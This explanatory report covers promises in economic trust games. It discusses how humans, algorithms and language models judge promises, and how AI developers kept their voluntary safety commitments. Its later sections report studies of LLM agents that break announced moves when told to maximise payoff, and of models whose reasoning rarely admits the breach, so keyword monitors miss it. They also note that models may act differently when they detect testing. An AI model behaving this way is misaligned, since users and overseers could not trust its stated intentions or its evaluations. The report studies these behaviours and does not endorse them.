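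A bigger problem is an implausible standard error in the regression that supports the article's strongest claim. Mentioning money went with a 25-percentage-point lower chance of cooperation, with the other features held constant, and the table gives a standard error of 1 point. Such precision isn't credible with about 60 promises and a yes-or-no outcome. Even the simple difference in how often promises with and without money were kept has a standard error of about 12 points, and in the regressions on all 80 messages the standard error for money is 16 or 17 points.

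The standard error may be a misprint. If the correct figure were 10 points, the result would still be significant at the 5 percent level, but at 16 points it would not. Chen and Houser's claim that mentioning money is the single best predictor of defection also depends on the standard error, because the estimate for "we" is nearly as large, at 22 points. The data support the conclusion that broken promises contained more talk of money and more "we", but they don't show which of the two matters.

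They also hadn't predicted it. Their hypotheses were about which cues would persuade *readers*, and they offered the business-deal explanation after seeing what Senders did. That is a normal way to make a discovery, but it makes replication more important, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

Bradley's messages are the closest thing to a test. Three of his 27 groups contain promises that name "12 tokens" or "the most money", 215 messages in all. Their Senders' overall cooperation rate was within 1 percentage point of the prediction, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. These messages probably make up a large part of the category used to make the prediction, which would make any real difference look smaller. A gap as wide as the one in Chen and Houser's data should still have been visible, but a modest one might not have been.

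*Golden Balls* doesn't support the money cue either. The 153 contestants who said that half the jackpot would be enough for them were 2 percentage points less likely to split than others, with a standard error of 4. The comparison is loose, because saying that half is enough is different from pointing out what the listener stands to gain.

People sometimes break promises of specific sums. In a partnership experiment by Cason (2012), one player controlled how to divide the proceeds and could offer the other a bonus that nobody could enforce. These players most often offered an equal split, but they delivered it only about a quarter of the time. The experiment can't show whether promises that mention money are less reliable than others, because all of its promises mentioned money.

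Chen and Houser nevertheless advise consumers to be especially cautious of advertisements that include specific monetary commitments, such as large discounts. Their data do not support that advice. They did not separate promises that named a sum from those that referred vaguely to earnings, and all the promises concerned a game about money. Shoppers can also check an advertised discount, complain and go elsewhere, which a Receiver in a one-shot game cannot do.

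A proper test would not be hard to run. About 60 promises that mention money and 60 that don't would be enough to detect a fall in the keep rate from 70 to 45 percent four times out of five. Bradley's collection contains 389 promises, so a researcher could apply Chen and Houser's definition of money talk to those and compare the keep rates.

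## Do algorithms and language models judge promises better than people?

Software has beaten human Evaluators at predicting who will cooperate, both on *Golden Balls* and in laboratory games. This suggests that people miss useful information in what others say or in how they look and sound. But the *Golden Balls* algorithm also used contestants' faces, voices and ages. GPT-5 had only transcripts, and its advantage came almost entirely from recognising people who cooperated. Neither result shows that a program can tell false written promises from true ones.

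### Classifying, predicting and detecting lies

A program might classify a message as a promise, predict what its writer will do, or detect a false statement about a fact. Doing one of these tasks well is weak evidence that the program can do another well.

Language models classify messages about as well as research assistants. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) gave three models and three research assistants the same instructions for sorting messages from three published experiments, including Charness and Dufwenberg's die game. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Averaged over all categories, kappa was 0.75 between the models and the assistants, and 0.68 between the assistants and the original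 coding.

Using the models' classifications, Baranski and colleagues also reproduced Charness and Dufwenberg's finding that pairs were more likely to reach the efficient outcome when the Sender had promised. The models made systematic errors when players had developed their own shorthand, until the researchers explained the terms. Classifying messages with the models cost less than a fifth as much as using the assistants, which makes larger studies of promises affordable. But a correct label shows only that the Sender made a promise, not that the promise was truthful.

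Detecting a lie about a fact is also different from detecting a false promise. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) tested an algorithm on autobiographical statements. Invented details may leave traces in the wording of such statements, but a false promise to choose Left contains no invented details, so a program that detects made-up stories may be unable to detect it.

### Predicting who will steal on *Golden Balls*

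*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) compared people's judgments of clips of 430 *Golden Balls* finalists with an algorithm's. Nearly all the finalists said they meant to split, but 46 percent stole.

Facial analysis software scored emotions such as anger and happiness for the algorithm and tracked where each contestant looked. The algorithm also used the pitch and loudness of the voice, the number of words, how positive the words were, and the contestant's age, sex and possible prize. It relied partly on human judgment, because another input was Turmunkh and colleagues' record of who had made an explicit or implicit promise.

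Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained the algorithm on 302 of the clips and tested it on the other 128. The algorithm combines many decision trees, each of which sorts contestants by criteria such as whether they are above a certain age. The 615 human Evaluators each watched 20 clips and stated the probability that the contestant in each would steal. They could earn $5 under a rule that rewarded honest estimates.

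| | Evaluators | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 53.5% | 65.6% |
| Wrongly predicted split | 24.7% | 14.8% |
| Wrongly predicted steal | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen contestant who stole got a higher predicted risk of stealing than a randomly chosen one who split. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC measures how well a predictor ranks people, even if all its estimates are too high or too low.

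The Evaluators did slightly better than chance by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's test, but someone who always predicted "split" would have been right about 54 percent of the time. The algorithm was clearly more accurate than that, although its measured accuracy, based on 128 test clips, has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Most of the algorithm's advantage came from identifying contestants who stole. If 46 percent of the contestants in the clips stole, the algorithm correctly identified about 68 percent of them, and the Evaluators about 46 percent. Of the contestants who split, the algorithm correctly identified 64 percent and the Evaluators 60 percent.

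Evaluators who learned after each clip what the contestant had done were no more accurate than those who did not. The Evaluators' estimates of their own accuracy did not correlate with their results.

It is hard to say how much of the algorithm's success came from the promises themselves, because two of its most important inputs, the contestant's age and the prize, were not part of the promise. Wording also mattered. Contestants who made explicit, unconditional promises were 43 percent less likely to steal than those who didn't, but those whose words were more positive than the median were a third more likely to steal than the others.

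The facial and vocal cues are harder to interpret. In the raw data, contestants who looked sadder or spoke more quietly stole more often, but after accounting for the other inputs, the algorithm predicted that both groups would steal less often. Such reversals can happen when cues overlap, so a viewer should not take any one of them as a sign of dishonesty.

Another group of Evaluators watched the clips with the sound off and did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The little information people used therefore seems to have come from the words or the voice. The algorithm may have found information in the faces that people missed, but written promises don't contain that information.

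### GPT-5 and transcripts

In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann (2026) asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and human forecasters to predict from words alone what players in three laboratory games did after talking. They gave both the same transcripts and paid the human forecasters for accuracy. The games differed in how far the players' interests coincided and in who could talk to whom.

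GPT-5 was consistently more accurate than the human forecasters. It did best when the players' interests aligned and both could send messages. But almost all of its advantage came from predicting cooperation, and both GPT-5 and the forecasters predicted defection poorly.

Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that messages contain information about future behaviour that people underuse. That may be right, but accuracy on cooperators alone doesn't establish it. A forecaster who predicts cooperation more often will be right about more cooperators, even if she ignores the transcripts. If most players cooperate, as is likely when their interests coincide, her overall accuracy will rise too. A better test is whether GPT-5 distinguishes cooperators from defectors better than people do.

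Other models may not lean the same way. The working paper *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* found that the older GPT-4 Turbo was too optimistic about human cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models what share of the money people return in a trust game. People return 37 percent on average. GPT-4.1's predictions were close to the human pattern, but GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns.

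### Why missing defectors matters

Overall accuracy can improve even when no more false promises are caught. Suppose Senders keep 60 of 100 promises, and a hypothetical human Evaluator and a hypothetical program each judge them.

| | Evaluator | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Kept promises predicted to be kept | 42 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Broken promises predicted to be broken | 12 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Correct predictions | 54 | 67 |

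The program makes 13 more correct predictions, but it detects fewer broken promises. In Bradley's token game, a Receiver who went In whenever the program predicted cooperation would rely on 87 promises, of which Senders kept 57. She would average 7.9 tokens on these, slightly less than the 8 she would get by staying Out.

The program's warnings would still be useful for catching false promises. Of the 13 promises it expects Senders to break, 10 are false, compared with 12 of the 30 that the Evaluator expects them to break. But the lack of a warning gives little reassurance that a promise is true.

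### How much weight do models give to a promise?

Newer models can make the same error in a more extreme form. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on records of 42 students at a Chinese university. Each student played six rounds of a game like the prisoner's dilemma with each of five AI agents, and could talk with the agent before each decision. Of the students' statements about what they would do, 96 percent announced cooperation, and the students broke 28 percent of those.

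The researchers first gave the models only both players' choices from earlier rounds of the game, then added the conversation from the current round. The table covers the 646 rounds in which the student stated a decision. The last row is calculated from the number of statements the students kept.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct when students kept their word | Correct when they broke it | Correct overall |
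|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | 76% | 65% | 73% |
| Earlier choices and current conversation | 95% | 17% | 74% |
| Belief in every statement | 100% | 0% | 73% |

With the conversation added, the models did barely better than someone who believed everything. Without it, they predicted that students would do as they said in 76 percent of the rounds where the students did so and 35 percent of the rounds where they didn't, a gap of 41 points. Adding the conversation reduced the gap to 12 points.

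The dialogue had some predictive value. Predictions from dialogue alone had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for predictions from the full record of choices. Adding all the dialogue to that record left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.79. The models therefore still ranked decisions about as well, but they gave stated intentions so much weight that they predicted cooperation with a probability above 50 percent for most broken promises. A user could catch more of these by requiring a higher predicted probability before trusting anyone.

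Zhang and colleagues looked separately at rounds in which students announced a choice they had not made before in that game, as when someone who has always defected promises to cooperate. From the earlier choices alone, the models estimated a 13 percent chance that these students would keep their word. With the current conversation, the estimate rose to 69 percent. The students actually kept their word in about 40 percent of these rounds, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 53 rounds and 20 students.

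The models' average estimate for these rounds fell from 69 to 40 percent when the researchers listed what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, which corrected much of the error. The models did less well when they had to work out this record from the earlier conversations. A Receiver who has only a single note from a stranger cannot give them such a record.

The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the largest model had only 36 billion parameters. A stronger model allowed to reason step by step might weigh promises more sensibly.

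### Do people take a program's advice?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which participants read autobiographical statements and then saw an algorithm's prediction. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants, but they overruled it so often that their own accuracy was no better than chance.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspected that the order mattered and tested this with 597 new Evaluators, who all watched the same 20 clips. The algorithm had put the chance of stealing above 70 percent in four clips and the chance of splitting above 70 percent in another four. Two groups of Evaluators saw flags on four of these eight clips, two marking stealing as very likely and two marking it as very unlikely. One group saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards. A control group saw no flags. Three in four flags were correct, but the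 researchers did not tell the Evaluators this.

| When Evaluators saw the flag | Estimated chance of stealing, low-risk clips | Estimated chance of stealing, high-risk clips | Correct, low-risk clips | Correct, high-risk clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 44% | 63% | 41% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% | 63% | 47% |

Early flags moved estimates much further than late ones, and only early flags raised accuracy significantly. Part of the early group's lead looks like luck, because that group was also about 3 points more accurate on clips without flags, even before it saw its first flag. After allowing for this, early flags raised accuracy by 6 points on low-risk clips and 14 points on high-risk ones. The Evaluators would still have done better by following every flag, which would have made them right 75 percent of the time.

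Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias. People who see the flag first look for signs that support it, and those who have already formed an opinion stick to that opinion. The Evaluators' accounts fit this explanation, as 71 percent of those who saw flags early said they had followed the algorithm or combined its advice with their own view, compared with 35 percent of those who saw them late. The two groups thought the flags were about equally accurate. They also watched the clips for about the same time, so the early group doesn't seem to have used the flags to save effort.

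If that explanation is right, early flags will also make people more confident when the flag is wrong. Across all the test clips, the algorithm was correct for 79 percent of the contestants it rated very unlikely to steal but only 64 percent of those it rated very likely to, so more than a third of the people it flagged as very likely to steal split the money.

People sometimes follow advice that comes after they have seen a statement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which participants could buy an algorithm's advice at that point. Only a third bought it, but those who did followed it closely.

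### New games and new Senders

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested their algorithm on clips from the same show it was trained on, so their results show how well it judges new contestants in a familiar game. An algorithm that had learned from the show to rate conditional promises as less credible would make mistakes in Bradley's token game, where such promises were a sign of cooperation.

A language model needs no training on a particular game, but it can still miss what is different about a new situation. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, students cooperated in 71 percent of rounds with an agent instructed to be highly agreeable and in 55 percent with one instructed to be highly extraverted. The eight models were given all the choices and conversations, yet on average they predicted 64 percent for the agreeable agent and 63 percent for the extraverted one.

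Senders may also change what they write once they know that a program will read it. The *Golden Balls* contestants had no reason to think about algorithms, since the show ended in 2009. A Sender who knows that a model weighs stated intentions heavily can state one. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by adding a sentence such as "I will choose to cooperate this round" to conversations in which the student had stated no decision. The models' accuracy rose from 75 to 98 percent when the sentence matched what the student did and fell to 8 percent when it didn't.

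Some cues are harder to manipulate than others. A contestant can add an "I will" or sound less cheerful, but she can't change her age. An algorithm that has to stay accurate after people learn how it works may therefore depend more on traits such as age than on what people write.

### Bias in judging whom to trust

In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, contestants above the median age were 30 percent less likely to steal than younger ones, so using age made the algorithm more accurate. Using age also meant that an honest young contestant started with a worse rating than an honest older one who said the same thing.

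Language models can favour some groups even when there is no behaviour to predict. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave five models, including GPT-5, descriptions of invented people and asked for decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied in competence, kindness, integrity, age, sex and religion. Across 43,200 simulated decisions, age, sex and religion affected the models more strongly and systematically than they affected human participants. Some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while others were nearly neutral, so a user would have to test the model she plans to rely on.

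In Lerman and Dover's study, which did not involve promises, the models also generally gave more weight than people did to descriptions of someone as kind. Lerman and Dover suggest that current models may overvalue explicitly friendly language. This may matter for judging promises, because a false promise can easily contain such language. On *Golden Balls*, contestants who used more positive words were more likely to steal.

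## What changes when an AI system writes or makes the promise?

A language model can write a promise for a person to send, or make one about its own behaviour. In the main experiment on model-written promises, people kept them about as often as promises they had written themselves, but readers could learn less from the model-written ones. When the model makes a promise about its own behaviour, an evaluator can put it in the same situation many times and count how often it keeps the promise.

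### Promises written by ChatGPT

In an early working paper, *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) first tested whether readers could recognise a promise written by ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) for messages that would persuade a Receiver in the die game to choose In, and mixed ten of these with ten that people had written in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. Each of 99 people in the UK read three messages of each kind and earned £0.15 for every one they attributed correctly. They got 3.23 out of 6 right on average, not significantly better than the 3 expected from guessing.

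Messages varied widely around this average. For example, 77 percent of readers thought a person had written "Trust me, choose IN and I'll ROLL. You have my word on this," but only 15 percent thought so of a message that began "Greetings, fellow player!" Readers most often took the three shortest ChatGPT messages for human. For the main experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues kept five messages that at least half of readers had taken for human, so their results apply to AI promises selected for sounding human.

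The main experiment had 1,082 participants, who played the die game online for smaller sums. The break-even probability was still one half. One group could not send messages and another could write freely. In the third group, Senders could write their own message or send one of the five ChatGPT promises, and Receivers knew this.

| | No messages | Free messages | Free messages or AI promises |
|---|---|---|---|
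| Receivers who went In | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Senders who cooperated | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Senders who promised | – | 56% | 82% |
| Trust rate for promises | – | 62% | 57% |
| Keep rate for promises | – | 79% | 78% |

Senders made many more promises when they could pick one from a list of AI-written promises, and they kept them just as often. Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that receivers believed these promises less, but the evidence for that is weak. The 5-point gap in trust is smaller than its standard error. Receivers also estimated that 57 percent of promisers would cooperate, compared with 63 percent in the group without AI promises, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.058). In both groups, promisers cooperated far more often than receivers estimated.

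Bogliacino and colleagues expected less trustworthy Senders to let ChatGPT write their promises, because they would feel less guilty about breaking promises they had not written themselves. But Senders kept 78 percent of the ChatGPT promises (101 of 129) and 79 percent of the promises that others in the same group wrote themselves (15 of 19). Nineteen promises are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The 100 promisers who had no access to ChatGPT are a better comparison, and 79 percent of them also kept their promises.

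Cooperation was also 10 points higher in the group with AI promises than in the group with free messages only, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). Bogliacino and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger number of promises, which would fit the view that people feel bound by their word. In their own decomposition, however, the extra promises account for only about 4 points. The rest comes from the 33 Senders who made no promise but cooperated more often than expected, a group too small to support a firm conclusion.

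### What readers lose

A promise was weaker evidence of cooperation when Senders could send one written by ChatGPT with a single click. Among Senders who had to write their own messages, 67 percent of cooperators and 35 percent of defectors made a promise, so a promise roughly doubled the odds that the Sender would cooperate (a likelihood ratio of 1.9). When ChatGPT promises were available, the figures were 85 and 73 percent, and the ratio fell to 1.2. Promises that Receivers ask for are also weak evidence, because nearly everyone makes them.

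Only one Sender advised the Receiver to stay Out when ChatGPT promises were available. When Senders could only write freely, 15 percent of messages gave this advice, and only 37 percent of the people who wrote those messages cooperated.

Receivers instead seem to have been too distrustful of Senders who sent no message. In the group with AI promises, they trusted only 9 of these 32 Senders, although 21 of the 32 cooperated. Going In with all 32 would have earned Receivers about £1.64 on average, compared with £1.25 for staying Out.

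A language model also lets Senders produce long, detailed and grammatical promises with little effort. These features were poor guides to honesty even when Senders wrote their own promises, so readers lose little information when a model does the writing. The greater danger is that readers will keep trusting polished promises after everyone can produce them. A well-written note is also no longer a sign that its sender made an effort, though extra effort didn't predict honesty in Bradley's slider experiment.

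Losing signs of a Sender's confusion may be more serious. If a Sender who has misunderstood the game asks a model to write a promise, the message will probably describe the game correctly and hide the misunderstanding from evaluators.

Mentions of money may also mean something different in AI-written promises. Three of the five ChatGPT promises explicitly refer to money or earnings, yet Senders kept 78 percent of the AI promises overall. One explanation of Chen and Houser's result is that people who care most about money are the most likely to write about it. If so, mentions of money should stop predicting whether a promise is kept when ChatGPT chooses the words. Comparing how often Senders kept each of the five promises would be a simple test, though Senders still chose which one to send.

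The same applies to explicit commitments. Four of the five promises state that the Sender will roll. The fifth says only that both players "can win big" if the Receiver chooses In, and Bradley would not have counted that as a promise. Defectors who dislike writing "I will" may find it easier to click on those words, but keep rates are similar, so there is no evidence that many did.

### Telling readers that a model was involved

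Readers can sometimes recognise a model's writing when nobody has selected it for sounding human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decision. According to a news report on the study, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), outside readers could not tell ChatGPT's choices from people's until they read a short justification, because ChatGPT tended to use technical language and concentrate on the money.

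Readers can't tell whether a promise is true just by recognising that an AI wrote it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, although Petrova reports that it usually made cooperative choices. They behaved normally when they were unsure whether ChatGPT was involved. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty" in how people perceive messages that AI wrote or helped to write. Labelling AI-written promises might therefore reduce trust without helping readers choose whom to trust.

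A model can also change what the Receiver reads without writing the promise itself. In one treatment in *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (Dempsey, 2026), a model edits players' messages for tone and clarity, and in another it summarises them. A Receiver who saw only a summary could learn that the Sender had made a promise, but could not judge the Sender's own wording.

### When a model states what it will do

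Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied models that announce their own moves. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose a move. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own outcome. The table shows how often agents chose a different move from the one they had announced, in groups where all five used the same model.

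| Model | Lowest share of announcements broken | Highest share of announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 62% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (Weakest Link) | 97% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 99% (El Farol Bar) |

The incentives explain part of this variation. In Weakest Link, every player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and effort is costly. If all five announce the same effort and expect one another to make it, nobody gains by doing more or less, so the announcements are self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But each person earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, so a promise to order the cheap one is as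 easy to doubt as a promise to choose Left.

Agents in these games can break an announcement by cooperating after saying they wouldn't, so a broken announcement is not always a broken promise. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma broke 98 percent of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average, almost the maximum for a group that cooperates. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 percent of theirs and ordered the expensive dish, which left everyone with 2.

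Keeping one's word doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, about 90 percent of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, which made them honest but no more cooperative. A Receiver therefore needs to know how often promises to cooperate are kept, which can't be worked out from the overall rate of broken announcements.

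An agent that believes such promises can lose badly. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, but the others ordered the expensive one. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave too much weight to students' stated intentions.

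### Announcements the model did not choose

An earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had a more alarming result. Nine models played single rounds of the same six games and departed from their announcements in 57 percent of cases. The rates ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57 percent and GPT-5 at 64 percent.

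But the researchers had assigned the announcements. They told each model what it had supposedly announced, going through every possible announcement in turn, and asked for its actual move. In the three games with two options, a model that ignored its assigned announcement would depart from it half the time. In the three games with six options, it would do so five sixths of the time, making the average across all six games 67 percent. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7 percent, which suggests that it ignored the announcement. That is a different fault from making an insincere promise. Qwen3-30B's much lower rate suggests that the assigned announcement influenced its move, or that it simply copied the announcement.

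When the models could gain by departing from the announcement, they did so 73 percent of the time if it wouldn't harm the group, but only 38 percent of the time if it would. The two kinds of opportunity came from different games, so the gap doesn't show that concern for the group held the models back.

Both studies told the models to pursue their own payoff. Models can behave very differently under other instructions. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran experiments in which 675 people could choose between human and AI partners, and they describe the AI agents as excessively prosocial. A high rate of broken promises among agents told to maximise their earnings is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary assistant breaks its promises.

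### Can a model predict what it will do?

*When Agents Lie* reports that in the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already stated the intention to do so in more than 90 percent of cases. Such plans can therefore help to identify insincere promises, which the records of human trust games rarely do. Shi and colleagues caution, however, that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

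The plans are a weaker test of self-prediction than they seem, because each agent saw its plan again just before choosing. Its choice may match the plan because it followed the plan, not because it knew in advance what it would do. In some games, the plans also failed to match the choices. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 announced what it had planned and then did something else in 28 percent of all decisions.

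Models also don't reliably acknowledge in their reasoning that they are breaking a promise. In the study with assigned announcements, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of the conflict. A monitor that searched the reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would have missed most of these cases.

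Asking a model about its attitudes may not help much. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire about how much they trusted another agent. They compared the answers with how much the models invested with that agent and how easily it persuaded them. The correlation ranged from weak to strongly negative. These were older models, and trusting others is different from keeping promises, but the result is a reason to prefer observed behaviour to self-report.

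Models may also promise things they cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents whose promises fail because of how they are deployed. For example, a chatbot that cannot start a conversation might promise to remind a user about a meeting tomorrow. Like Marsili's mechanic, it promises something that won't happen, but in this case a reader can find that out in advance by checking which tools and memory the system has.

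### How a model differs from a human Sender

There is no settled evidence that language models feel guilt or dislike breaking their word. A model may still keep its promises reliably because its training or instructions favour doing so, but a reader can't assume that it has the motives that lead people to keep theirs.

Training also shapes how a model writes. If it has learned to sound friendly and confident, it will probably sound that way whether or not it keeps its promise. The cues in Chen and Houser and in Bradley came from differences between honest and dishonest people. Without new evidence, they provide no basis for judging two promises from the same model.

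### Measuring the keep rate by repeating the test

An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model will keep a promise can restore the same starting point and rerun the conversation as often as she likes. She can't do this with a person, because she can't erase the person's memory of the first conversation. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so different runs can produce different choices.

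Suppose an evaluator runs a model 200 times as the Sender in Bradley's token game. It promises Left in 150 runs and chooses Left in 120 of those. It keeps its promise 80 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a Receiver who meets the model in the same situation should go In and doesn't have to decide whether the promise sounds sincere.

The evaluator can also study a single promise by saving the conversation just after the model writes it, then repeatedly rerunning only the choice that follows. This shows how often the model keeps a promise with that exact wording, which no experiment with human Senders can measure. Repeating the test with and without a mention of money in the promise would show whether the mention affects the model's choice.

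Recording only the most common answer from repeated runs can make a model look more dependable than it is. If a model keeps a promise in 80 percent of single runs, it will keep it in at least three runs out of five about 94 percent of the time, but a user who relies on it once has only an 80 percent chance of seeing the promise kept. In the study with assigned announcements, Shi and colleagues ran every case five times and recorded the most common answer. On average, 98 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs agreed with the recorded answer, but only 69 percent of Qwen3-30B's did.

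### What can make the measured rate misleading

More runs make the estimate more precise for the situation tested, but not for others. GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent of its announcements in one game and 97 percent in another. Even within one game, the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second, after seeing the first round's results. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the stakes, the partner, the instructions and the history, ideally by sampling them from the situations in which people will use the model.

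A large number of runs can also provide less evidence than it appears to. Claude agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements in Weakest Link, but these came from only 20 groups, whose members watched one another for ten rounds. If each group counts as one observation, the data are compatible with up to about 14 percent of such groups breaking at least one announcement. The agents had little to gain from breaking an announcement in that game, so their perfect record is weak evidence of how they would behave under strong temptation.

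A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Shi and colleagues cite Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who found that strategic dishonesty can undermine safety evaluations. An evaluator can make a test resemble ordinary use, but it is hard to be sure that the model cannot tell the difference. If it can, repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

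Finally, the rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If a developer updates the model, or a user gives it new tools or different instructions, the evaluator has to measure the rate again. If the developer trains the model on the evaluator's scenarios, the model may learn to keep its promises only in those, so the evaluator should keep some of them secret.

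## How far do the findings apply to AI developers' safety assurances?

Companies that develop AI publish safety assurances, which are written statements of what they will do to keep their systems safe. They may promise, for example, to test a model before release or to let outsiders inspect it. Regulators, customers and employees have to decide how far to rely on these statements, much as a Receiver does. However, they can't rerun a company hundreds of times to see how often it keeps a promise, as an evaluator can with an AI model.

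No published study seems to have measured whether readers can predict which assurances developers will keep, although researchers have checked what companies did after making promises. Applying the laboratory findings to companies therefore relies on an analogy that is weak in several ways.

### Laboratory promises and company promises

| | Trust game | Developer's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Author | One person, who also makes the choice | Many people, some of whom may have no say in the later decision |
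| What the promise covers | One choice, minutes later | Conduct over months or years |
| Reputation | Strangers who play once | A named company that will need people's trust again |
| Terms | Fixed once the Sender has written the message | The company can usually revise them |
| Breach | The experimenter records it | Outsiders may not see it, or may disagree about it |

The number of authors matters because the main explanations of why people keep promises concern individual feelings. A Sender chooses the words of her own promise and may feel guilty about breaking it. In a company, a policy team may draft a promise, the chief executive may announce it, and somebody else may decide two years later whether to keep it. In the nearest laboratory evidence, Nielsen and colleagues found that two-person teams consistently broke their promises when the partners could confer. A team of two is a poor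 model of a large company, but the result is a reason not to assume that people feel as bound by their organisation's promises as by their own.

Reputation should make companies more reliable than anonymous Senders, because a company that will need trust later has a selfish reason to keep its promises now. This incentive works only if people can see what the company did. A developer may skip a promised test without anything going wrong, or keep every promise and still have an accident. Outsiders are then like the Receiver in the die game, who cannot work out the Sender's choice from the result.

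A company's broken promise is also weaker evidence of its original intention than a promise broken within minutes, because a developer may find after two years that a safeguard costs far more than it expected or that its rivals have caught up.

It would also be hard to test whether particular words predict what AI companies do, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and each is under different pressures. Chen and Houser, by contrast, could compare 62 promises from people who faced similar payoffs.

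### What companies did after signing

The most detailed record is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

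Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they copied word for word from the text. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

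These scores are not keep rates. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may protect their weights well and keep the details quiet. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent. Only the lower one is possible, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21 percent.)

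Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did other things that worked against it. And a company may have done what it promised for reasons other than the promise. For example, all sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway.

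All these companies signed nearly the same text, so a reader could not have predicted from the wording that OpenAI would score 83 percent and Apple 13. Knowing something about the signers would have helped. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the others. Part of these gaps may reflect differences in how much companies publish and how long they had to act. Apple, for example, had only five months.

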